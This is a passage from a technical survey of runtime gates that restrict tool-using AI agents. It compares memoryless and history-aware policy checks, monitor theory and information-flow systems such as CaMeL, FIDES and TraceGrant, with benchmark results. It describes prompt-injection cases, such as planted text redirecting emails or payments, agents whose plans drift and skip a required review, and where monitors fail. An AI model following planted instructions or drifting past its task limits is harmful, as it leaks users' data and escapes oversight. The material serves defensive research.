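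|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

An ordinary Slack task might be to summarize an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link that the user never typed, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. The rule can't distinguish Bob's link from an attacker's, so it blocks both.

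A defect in the Slack rules had hidden some of this loss of utility. One condition checked an argument named `recipient`, but the compiler had applied it to several tools that don't have that argument, so it never blocked anything on those tools. Fixing this reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut benign utility from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the rule now blocked legitimate work.

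Rules written for each task have a similar problem when the task is long. Progent's utility drops sharply in *AgentDyn* (2026), where tasks average 7.1 steps, because accurate rules are harder to write when the agent has many tools.

Rules that cover a policy broadly can also block almost everything. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded medical tasks through their compiled rules, which covered much more of the 88-rule policy than the hand-written checks did. In ordinary tasks where the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked all 89 runs in one configuration and 79 of 84 in another. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. A live agent could have done so after a refusal, but the actions in a recording are fixed. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not usefulness, so it is unclear how many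 tasks a live agent would have finished. They warn that developers may turn off protections that get in the way too often.

A company can reduce refusals by accepting more recipients as known, such as everyone in its transaction history, but attackers may then try to get into that history. Someone could send the company a small, unexpected payment and become a known recipient whom the invoice agent is allowed to pay. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so NOMOS's 0% doesn't measure this risk. Yu and colleagues suggest restricting such rules by the direction or age of the earlier transaction, or asking the user to confirm.

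## How permitted calls combine into a forbidden result

Rules that are correct for each call can still let an agent do something forbidden. A gate with no memory, for example, can enforce the bookkeeper's €10,000 limit only by refusing ordinary payments too. Giving the gate a record of the run lets it enforce many more policies, but it still misses violations that appear only when someone compares runs.

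### What a memoryless gate accepts

A memoryless gate allows or blocks each call based on that call alone. Let A be the set of calls it allows. Only calls in A can run, and they can run in any order and any number of times, because earlier calls don't affect the gate's decisions. The sequences that can run are therefore exactly A*, the set of all finite sequences of calls from A.

Now let H be the set of harmful sequences. The gate stops all of them under this condition:

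H ∩ A* = ∅ ⇔ every sequence in H contains at least one call outside A

A theft that needs a payment to an unlisted account meets the condition, because the gate can refuse that payment, but nine permitted payments that together exceed the budget do not.

The gate has to allow every call that the company's legitimate tasks need, or some of those tasks will fail. If a harmful sequence uses only those calls, a gate that checks each call separately will let it through. The designer then has to refuse some legitimate tasks or accept that the harm is possible. More detailed argument checks help only if the harmful sequence contains a call that no legitimate task needs.

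Fixed tool lists, argument checks and saved permission rules are memoryless, meaning that earlier calls do not affect whether they permit the current one. A spending cap is not memoryless, because it stores a total. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues built are not strictly memoryless either, since they check a database that earlier calls may have changed. A gate that asks a person can also take earlier calls into account, but only if that person remembers them.

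### Two histories, one call

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find out why a software deployment failed. The agent is allowed to select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, and to send production traffic to whichever version is selected. Each change is acceptable on its own, but making both with no review in between would put unreviewed code in front of customers.

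| What the agent has already done | Next call | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| selected the unreviewed version, then recorded a review | send production traffic to the selected version | allow |
| selected the unreviewed version | send production traffic to the selected version | refuse |

The next call is identical in both rows, so a memoryless gate must return the same decision for both. The unsafe history can arise without an attacker if the agent revises its own plan, replaces the original goal with "production responds" and drops the review.

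Zhu and Wang reduce the example to a short proof. Let a and b be two calls, and let the policy permit doing nothing, a alone or b alone, but not a followed by b. If a memoryless gate allows b, the forbidden sequence ab can run. If it refuses b, it also blocks b alone, which is safe. Therefore, no memoryless gate can both stop ab and permit each safe call.

They also compared several kinds of check on 48 pairs of simulated workflows. Each pair had one harmless version and one in which the agent's plan drifted outside its task. A memoryless allowlist let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of the 48 drifted cases. Checking each call against the agent's declared purpose did no better. A check of the final state detected all 33, but only after the damage was done. The agent never reached a forbidden state when the check used the full history. All of these checks let every harmless version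 finish.

The history check still let 11 drifted cases through. Most of them widened the agent's access to resources or relied on an outdated approval, and a list of past calls shows neither. Zhu and Wang built the workflows to contain such violations, so 33 in 48 doesn't estimate how often real agents commit them.

### Four kinds of combination

The simplest combinations are calls whose amounts add up to too much, and a running total is enough to catch them. The amounts can be of information as well as money. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to tell a colleague about a few free afternoons, but not to reveal the whole month's calendar one afternoon at a time.

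An agent can also leak data by copying it into a file with a harmless name. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent email suppliers about deliveries. The agent reads the payroll, writes some of the figures into `delivery-notes.txt` and sends that file to a supplier. Each call is permitted, because the agent is allowed to read the payroll and write notes, and the supplier's address is on the allowlist. Scanning the attachment might catch an exact copy, but probably not a summary. To refuse the email reliably, the gate needs a record of where the file's contents came from.

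Such paths are hard to list in advance. *ChainCaps* (2026), which presents a system for controlling chains of tool calls, points out that the exact chain depends on the wording of the request, the documents the agent retrieves and the results tools return. The unsafe path may therefore be unknown until the agent takes it.

Archiving a file and later deleting the archive can destroy the last copy. The invoice agent moves last year's ledger into an archive to save space, which loses no data. A month later, it deletes old archives as part of a routine cleanup, including the only copy of the ledger. The delete command looks the same whether or not the original still exists. A gate that keeps no record between sessions would miss the problem, because the two steps are a month apart.

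Authority can also pass between agents. Suppose one agent can edit the list of approved payees but can't make payments, while another can pay anyone on the list but can't edit it. Neither agent can pay an unapproved payee on its own. But if the payment agent can send requests to the list agent, the two together can pay anyone. Accountants separate these duties between employees so that no one person can both approve a payee and pay them.

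Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. Spera writes rules of the form "a system with everything in set S can also obtain T", and defines the closure cl(X) as everything reachable from a starting set X. The closure is easy to compute. Start with X, add whatever the rules unlock, and repeat until nothing new appears. With a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together unlock a forbidden capability f, the closures are:

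cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Testing each agent separately reveals nothing wrong, but testing the combined set reveals f immediately. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades. A company could run the combined test before deploying a group of agents, but it would have to write down the rules first, and the test can't detect a danger that depends on a missing rule.

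Spera found steps that depend on several earlier ones in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of tool use. These tasks were ordinary work, and the figure doesn't measure how often such steps lead to harm.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks built from harmless-looking tool calls succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 cases. The tests covered agents and defences written into prompts, but not rule-based gates.

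Evidence from a rule-based system also suggests that combinations of calls are harder to judge than single calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a gate that uses logical rules about tools, data sources and destinations. A version without the reasoning that connects sources to destinations still judged single calls correctly but failed on forbidden combinations.

### What a gate can enforce with a full record

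Suppose the gate now has a complete and accurate record of the run so far. Such a gate is a monitor that observes each step a program is about to take and can halt the program before a violation. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that this kind of monitor can enforce only *safety properties*.

In this technical sense, a safety property forbids some bad event. Any violation has to show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Let G be the set of runs that the policy permits. G is a safety property if every run σ outside it satisfies this condition:

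σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃ i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run. In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that is already beyond repair.

The result follows from what the monitor has to work with:

- It has only the current run, so it has to judge each run on its own.
- It can't excuse a bad beginning because of a good ending that may follow, since the run might stop before then.
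- It has to act after a finite number of steps.

Any policy that fits these three limits is a safety property. Many of the company's policies fit, but some do not:

| Policy | Safety property? | Can the gate enforce it by halting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than €10,000 | yes | yes, by stopping the payment that would cross the limit |
| Never send traffic to unreviewed code | yes | yes, if the gate remembers which version is selected |
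| Pay every valid invoice eventually | no, because a later step could always put it right | no |
| Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | yes, because a missed deadline is permanent | no, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
| Never let a proposed meeting time depend on private information | no, because it concerns several possible runs | no |

The fourth row shows that being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a policy. Schneider gives a similar example, a policy that a user must not wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but that does not end the user's wait.

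A monitor can work with very little memory. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor needs only two states. It starts in "not read" and moves to "read" when the program reads a file, after which it rejects any attempt to send. For the invoice agent, a similar monitor could block outside emails once the agent has opened the payroll. This would stop the leak through `delivery-notes.txt`, but it would also block a harmless delivery question later in the same run. More precise designs need to track where each piece of data went.

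Most gates on tool calls refuse one call and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the program. Schneider argues that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to the result. But a gate that can hold back a group of calls and release them only when the group is complete can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

### When the gate cannot recognize a step

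Schneider's monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The monitor also needs complete mediation, so a rule against sending after reading works only if it detects every way the program can read or send. Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the system.

A single `run_shell` call can carry out a whole forbidden sequence. A script can read the payroll, copy the figures and upload them, while the gate records only one permitted command. Even a complete history of past calls doesn't help the gate detect this if the history doesn't show what each call did.

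Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a limit on recognizing dangerous programs. Let Ext(p) be the set of all programs that compute the same thing as a dangerous program p. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every program in Ext(p), and *complete* if it blocks nothing else. No algorithm can be both. This follows from Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A finite denylist can't even be sound, because infinitely many programs behave like p.

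An allowlist that includes an interpreter only moves the danger from the program the agent requests to the data the interpreter receives, as Franco and Gershenson explain.

Whether an agent will run a dangerous program is decidable in principle, because real computers have limited time and memory. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably need an infeasible amount of computation. This doesn't rule out a sound gate that also blocks some safe programs. It doesn't undermine sandboxes either, because a sandbox limits a script without having to predict what it will do.

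### Policies that no single run can break

The last row of the table above is a different problem because even a gate that recognizes every step can't enforce that policy exactly. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a policy on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Any violation of a *k-safety* hyperproperty can be shown with at most k runs. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1.

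One example is a system that splits a secret into k shares, so that anyone with all the shares can reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must not output all k shares across all its runs. If each run outputs one share, no run looks wrong by itself. A gate could still handle this case by keeping its record from one run to the next, in effect treating all the runs as one long run, and refusing the last share.

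That approach fails when the run needed for comparison never takes place. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, illustrate this with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and permits it to share when the user is free or busy. It may not reveal *why* the user is busy. Consider two possible versions of the same week:

| | Version A | Version B |
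|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times | the same | the same |
| Reason for one busy period | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Time the assistant offers | slot 10 | slot 11 |

Both slots are free in both versions of the week, so either offer correctly answers the request. But the assistant's choice between them depends on the confidential reason, so a colleague who had learned its habits could take an offer of slot 11 as a sign that the user has an interview. Only one version of the week actually happens, so the gate can examine only one offer, which is acceptable on its own.

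Pandey and colleagues express the policy as a condition on every pair of possible runs t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the private calendar. D extracts the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, namely whether each slot is free. obs(t) is what the assistant sends, and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots and the recipient. If two runs match in everything the assistant may use, they must also match in what it discloses.

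### Why a single-run monitor finds nothing

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this policy. The proof is short:

1. Compare any run t with itself. What it discloses is equal to what it discloses, so the condition holds. Every run therefore complies when taken alone.
2. A monitor without false alarms can't flag a run that complies, so it can't flag any run.
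3. A monitor that flags nothing detects nothing.

The theorem holds however intelligent the monitor is and however much of the run it records, but it depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it avoided slot 10 to hide an interview. Most people would call flagging that run a success, but under the definition it is a false alarm, because the violation is a relation between runs and this run complies on its own. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but a monitor might still pick up useful clues in practice.

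The theorem also matters only if the assistant can choose between offers. If each set of free times allowed only one offer, the hidden reason could not affect the offer.

Randomness makes detection harder still. One assistant might choose between slots 10 and 11 by chance, while another chooses slot 11 only when there is an interview to hide. Both will sometimes offer slot 11, and a monitor can't identify which assistant made the offer from the offer, the task and the free times alone. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence but not certainty, because a small enough dependence on the interview can look like chance in any finite sample.

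### Accepting false alarms, comparing runs or hiding the reason

Pandey and colleagues conclude that there are three ways to detect such violations. They also describe a way to prevent them, which changes the information the agent receives. Applied to the scheduling assistant, the options are:

| Option | What the company does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept false alarms | blocks every offer once the assistant has read why the user is busy | blocks many harmless offers |
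| Audit offline | tests the assistant on calendars that differ only in the hidden reason | finds leaks only in testing or afterwards, and needs many runs |
| Compare runs before acting | runs the assistant again with a different hidden reason and compares the offers | an extra run each time, and random choices can differ |
| Withhold the private information | gives the assistant only the free and busy times | the assistant can't use the reasons for anything helpful |

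False alarms may be acceptable if a person can review them quickly or if a refusal does little harm. A milder version requires the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot. An ordinary gate can check that rule on a single run, and the rule keeps the hidden reason from affecting the offer. However, the gate would also refuse a later slot chosen for a good reason.

For a simple scheduling task, the principle of least privilege probably favors withholding the reasons, because the assistant doesn't need them. The choice is harder when the private details are useful, as when the user wants the assistant to move a casual lunch but not an interview. The company could then let the assistant plan privately with the full calendar and have a separate run write the outgoing message from only the free and busy times.

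### Evidence from existing guards and models

To find examples, Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that uses a solver, not a language model, to search for the shortest runs that pass every local check and still break the overall policy. The program found the scheduling pair. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search of small simulated systems.

The paper then considers six existing kinds of guard and eight types of violation, which involve the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the origin of data, consent and delegated authority. Approving tools one at a time covered none of the violations. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covered one. Systems that track data covered between three and seven. None of the six kinds of guard covered the scheduling violation, because none compares two runs.

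Pandey and colleagues surveyed the published designs and did not run the software. They gave each design credit for the strongest monitoring its description supports, so the real systems may do worse. The zero for approving tools one at a time depends on the assumption that the approver considers only the current action, but a real person may remember what the agent did earlier.

They also reproduced the scheduling example in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. The guard checked tool permissions, purpose, data origin and consent for each action. It allowed all three steps in both versions of the week, although the assistant offered different slots in each.

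In another test, nine language models judged the scheduling runs. Each model had 30 trials, made up of ten scenarios repeated three times:

| What the models judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The two violating runs, one action at a time | eight models never blocked anything, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 trials |
| Two harmless runs, one action at a time | seven models never blocked anything, DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 2 trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
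| An open attempt to forward data to an outsider | all nine models blocked it every time |
| The two violating runs side by side | eight models flagged them every time, and Llama-4-Maverick in 17 trials |

The result in the first row is nearly inevitable and doesn't show a failure of the models' judgement, because a model that receives one action from one run has no evidence of the violation. The last row is more useful because it suggests that most current models can recognize the problem when they have both runs, although Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that having the information isn't always enough.

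Pandey and colleagues tested whether agents actually leak information this way. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling tasks in which only the hidden reason varied, and found no leak, though with that many runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Their first analysis had shown a statistically significant leak, but when they read the raw output, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted an incidental difference in wording. An offline audit can therefore raise false alarms if it measures the wrong feature of the output.

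They did observe violations in a live test of cumulative consent. An agent running on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, had to share calendar information within an overall limit. Each disclosure was permissible, but too many together exceeded what the user had agreed to. Each condition had 60 runs:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 (33%) |
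| Tracks total disclosure and refuses once it passes the limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The guard that tracked the total eliminated the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. This kind of violation shows up within a single run, so Schneider's result allows for a monitor that stops it, and the theorem about comparing runs doesn't apply.

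The zero was predictable because the guard enforced the same limit that the test measured. Pandey and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the guard works as designed. The purpose check's failure is more informative because it shows that a second check on each action can add almost nothing when the harm comes from the total across actions. The risk also depends heavily on the model. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit in 60 runs, even without a guard.

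## Gates that track earlier calls and where data came from

A stateful gate must record the information needed to detect the violation it has to stop. A list of past calls is enough to show that the invoice agent never looked up a payee, but not that an attachment contains figures copied from the payroll. Existing designs record the order and results of calls, the origin and sensitivity of data, or the remaining parts of the task.

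### Sapien matches a payment to an earlier result

If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", rules written before the agent starts can't specify the recipient or the amount, because both are in the transaction history.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use this request to explain a gate that compares each call with the results of earlier ones. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the request and the tools' documentation, without reading any outside content. The policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. For the refund, it could look like this:

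```
list_transactions @ history
  . send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
               amount    = PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@ history` saves the result under that name. Each predicate is a short Python function that compares one argument with the saved result. If the only payment last week was $50 from Alice, the gate makes these decisions:

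| Proposed call, in order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money("Alice", 50)` | refuse | the agent has not read the transactions |
| `list_transactions()` | allow | the policy starts with this call |
| `send_money("Eve", 50)` | refuse | Eve sent nothing last week |
| `send_money("Alice", 500)` | refuse | nobody sent $500 |
| `send_money("Alice", 50)` | allow | both arguments match |
| `send_money("Alice", 50)` | refuse | the policy permits one payment |

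This policy has a gap if Bob also sent $500 that week. The gate checks the recipient and amount separately, so it would allow a $500 payment to Alice. The request would also be ambiguous in that case, and Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request.

When a task has several parts, a single call can fit more than one part. If a user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, an inbox search could serve either. Sapien tracks both possibilities until a later call fits only one, then drops the other.

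For some tasks, the full policy can't be written in advance. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do page", Sapien at first allows the agent only to fetch the page. A model then writes the rest of the policy from the page's contents. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence what the agent may do.

### What Sapien's policies rule out

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, then checked whether each policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is harsher than the usual one, in which the model may ignore planted text, so the results are not comparable with ordinary attack success rates.

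| Test | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools across 32 applications. Tiffany and colleagues wrote its attacks to target tools that the user's task needs, which is why a list of allowed tools does so badly there. The Toolathlon results are therefore better evidence that remembering earlier calls helps.

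On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien permitted depended on the meaning of content, such as what the agent wrote in a file or message. On Toolathlon, another 16% got through because the policy was looser than it needed to be. For example, it might restrict the agent to the right folder but not the right file.

The agent completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data, such as a policy written for "London Luxury Hotel" when the name in the database was "London Luxury". Sapien also slowed the agent down, mainly because writing the policy takes time. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66–144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12–62 seconds without a policy.

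### FORGE records what each action depended on

A gate that relies on a single ordered list of past events can make mistakes when several agents work at once. If one agent receives approval and another then queries a restricted database, the list shows an approval followed by a query, so the gate can allow the query even though the second agent never had permission.

FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any other that may depend on it. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws arrows to it from every message in the model's input. Before an action runs, FORGE collects every event that the action may depend on, directly or indirectly, and applies rules written in Datalog.

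One set of rules stops a coding agent from publishing code until a security scanner has checked every edit. In simplified form, with `:-` meaning "if", the rules are:

```
covered(E)    :- edit(E), passing_scan(S), depends_on(S, E).
uncovered(E)  :- edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A)       :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

In a demonstration, an agent added a search feature that put the user's text straight into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent's tests passed, and it tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked it because no scan had been run since the edit, and an earlier scan would not have counted. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent fixed the code, passed the scan and published.

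FORGE's arrows show only that one event *may* have depended on another. When a rule forbids an action because of what it depends on, extra arrows can lead to more blocking, which is why Palumbo and colleagues call them cautious. But when a rule permits an action because of an earlier approval, an extra arrow can make an unrelated approval count. In FORGE's airline policy, for example, a customer's confirmation can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and need not concern the same booking.

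### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of five agents that research drug safety. An agent had to get approval before querying a database, and approval for one session did not carry over to the next. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still answered the research question correctly in all 15 runs. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, because agents often tried the query first and asked for approval only after a refusal.

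On τ²-bench, three models attempted every airline and retail task four times. With FORGE, their average success rate rose 6.8 percentage points to 81.5% on airline tasks and 1.1 points to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from the tasks where FORGE blocked something, on which success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. Success on the other airline tasks stayed at 84.8%. This suggests that the refusals helped, probably because the agent learned from each one what to correct. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

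### Labels that follow the data

The graph shows which events may have influenced an action, but a gate's decision often also depends on whether a file contains secrets or text from strangers. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything made from it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the most common labels describe *integrity* (whether the data comes from a trusted source) and *confidentiality* (how secret it is).

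Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a confidentiality label that lists the people who may read the data. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, anything made from both x and y has this label:

R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one file, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a file that combines them. Integrity labels spread similarly, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. Before the agent sends an email, the gate checks that every recipient may read the data in it.

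Suppose the invoice agent has to prepare `report.csv` for an outside auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so a check on the address alone would pass. The raw invoice rows contain suppliers' bank details, which only the bookkeeper and the finance director may read, and only the director may read the payroll. The gate's decision depends on how the agent made the report:

| How the agent makes `report.csv` | Permitted readers | Email to the auditor |
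|---|---|---|
| A script copies the raw rows | bookkeeper, director | refused |
| A script calculates totals from the rows | bookkeeper, director | refused |
| An approved tool outputs only supplier names and totals | bookkeeper, director, auditor | allowed |
| The agent adds payroll totals to the approved report | director | refused |

The same check would stop the leak through `delivery-notes.txt`, because renaming or summarizing the payroll doesn't change its label. The check can also be stricter than necessary. The totals in the second row may be harmless, but the gate keeps the original restriction because it can't detect that the script removed the bank details.

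The third row needs an exception, known as *declassification*, in which the company decides that the approved tool's output is less sensitive than its input. The gate then relies on that tool to remove the bank details every time. To account for mistakes, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses a redaction tool's past failure rate to calculate how likely a later file is to contain sensitive data. A company could then refuse to send any report whose risk is above a chosen limit.

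The gate also needs a record of what each tool can read. Costa and colleagues give a tool's output the labels of everything the tool may have read. If the agent creates the report with `run_shell`, those labels could come from every file on the machine, so `report.csv` might inherit the payroll's restriction even if the script never opened the payroll.

### Why labels spread too far

Labels spread furthest when data passes through a language model. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, explain that every part of a model's input can influence its output. Measuring that influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. A conservative gate therefore gives each output the combined labels of the model's whole input.

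The agent's input includes the conversation so far, so restrictions build up. Suppose a rule forbids payments whenever the conversation contains untrusted text. An invoice written by a supplier is untrusted, so the agent loses access to `send_payment` as soon as it reads the first one, and the gate blocks all real payments as well as injected ones.

A milder rule blocks an outgoing email only if the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule with a document containing instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a written instruction against leaks sent the plans in all five runs. With the rule, none of the five attacks succeeded, and the agent could still email an internal report. This rule would let the invoice agent pay suppliers, but it would not restrict which ones.

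### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL avoids much of this spread by fixing the plan before the agent reads any outside text. One model writes a small program using only the user's request. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy at every tool call. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay invoice 1182, the program might be:

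```
invoice = read_invoice(1182)
payee, amount = extract(invoice)
send_payment(payee, amount)
```

Text in the invoice can't add a step to this program, such as an email to a competitor, but it can change the payee and the amount. The policy therefore has to check both values, for example by comparing the payee with the list of approved suppliers.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A fixed program works best when the request makes the steps clear. It is poorly suited to working through a to-do list, because the agent learns what to do only by reading the list.

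### FIDES hides only what would restrict the agent

Microsoft's FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan as it goes but hides some of the data from it:

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares its labels with those of the conversation.
2. If adding the result would make the conversation more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_invoice_0`.
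3. The model can use that name in a later call. FIDES substitutes the real value, with its labels, just before the policy check.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a separate model that has no tools.

The policy can require the choice of tool and recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the message body. For example, the agent can forward a summary of three emails to a colleague without reading the emails itself.

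FIDES can also limit the separate model's answer to yes or no. A planted instruction can't fit into one bit, so the policy may let the agent act on the answer. Zhou and Zhang object that one bit can still decide something important. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, a false "yes" is enough to leak it. The gate therefore has to check who is entitled to answer as well as the answer's length.

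### What labels cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but that Costa and colleagues read and judged to be harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's own counts were 160, 20 and 3.

| | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no gate | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
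| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task columns show benign utility. Hiding data recovered some of the tasks that simple label checks blocked, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without a gate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

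Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so they would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes, but they would still fail the tasks that the policy forbids.

Without the policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the model could still open the hidden text and follow it. Even with the checks, FIDES controls only the direct movement of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer a secret.

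Kim and colleagues built a similar system that replaces untrusted data with ID numbers and gives fewer permissions to the part of the agent that reads the data. No attacks succeeded against the system on AgentDojo. It scored 55.7% on a measure that combines task completion with resistance to attacks, compared with 27.8% for an ordinary agent.

### Tracking the origin of each argument

A gate can check where each important argument came from instead of labelling the whole conversation. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy that permits some actions after the agent has read untrusted text, but only if the user asked for the action and the recipient comes from the request or a trusted record. For the invoice agent, the gate would accept an account number from the payee list but reject one that appears only in an invoice.

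They compared this policy with FIDES's label policy by running both in FORGE. All three agents below also received a reminder of the user's request after each set of tool results:

| | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES's label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Policy on the origin of arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking individual arguments almost doubled the number of tasks completed, with nearly the same protection. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, because Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard agent, which can't hide data in variables. But it shows how much useful work a gate can lose by treating everything in a conversation as equally suspect. Checking individual arguments still lost about a quarter of the tasks that the agent completed without a gate.

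### TraceGrant's ledger of obligations

Origin labels don't tell the gate whether a permitted action is due yet or has already happened. TraceGrant, the system by Liao and colleagues, tracks this with a *contract* and a ledger. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, and ordinary code checks it. The contract specifies:

- which actions the agent may take
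- which steps it must complete, and in what order
- which sources may supply missing details, such as a recipient's address
- what evidence will show that each step is complete

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. The contract permits one email but leaves the address blank. The workspace then returns the owner's address, along with planted text that asks for a copy to someone else:

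| Event | What TraceGrant does |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes sending the report before finding the owner | refuses, because an earlier step is incomplete |
| The workspace returns the owner's address and the planted text | accepts the owner's address as evidence for the blank |
| The agent proposes an email to the planted address | refuses, because the contract has no place for another recipient |
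| The agent proposes an email to the owner | issues an approval that works once |
| The email tool reports an error | keeps the step open |
| A retry succeeds | compares the actual call with the approval and closes the step |

The agent can't report success until TraceGrant has verified every required step. This check also catches unintentional mistakes, such as treating a failed payment as complete.

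No attacks succeeded in 949 cases on AgentDojo or 400 on Agent Security Bench, and the agent still completed 77.3% and 83.0% of the users' tasks, respectively, while under attack. The benchmarks' fixed attacks don't cover every way of deceiving the system. If an attacker changes the owner's address in the workspace, TraceGrant may accept it as valid evidence. TraceGrant also relies on other tools to keep a message's contents secret, so keeping bank details out of the report would require labels as well.

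### Checking a new plan before the agent follows it

An agent on a long task may create its own subgoals, and these can drift from the original request, as when the deployment agent dropped the code review. Zhu and Wang check changes to the agent's goals before it can act on them.

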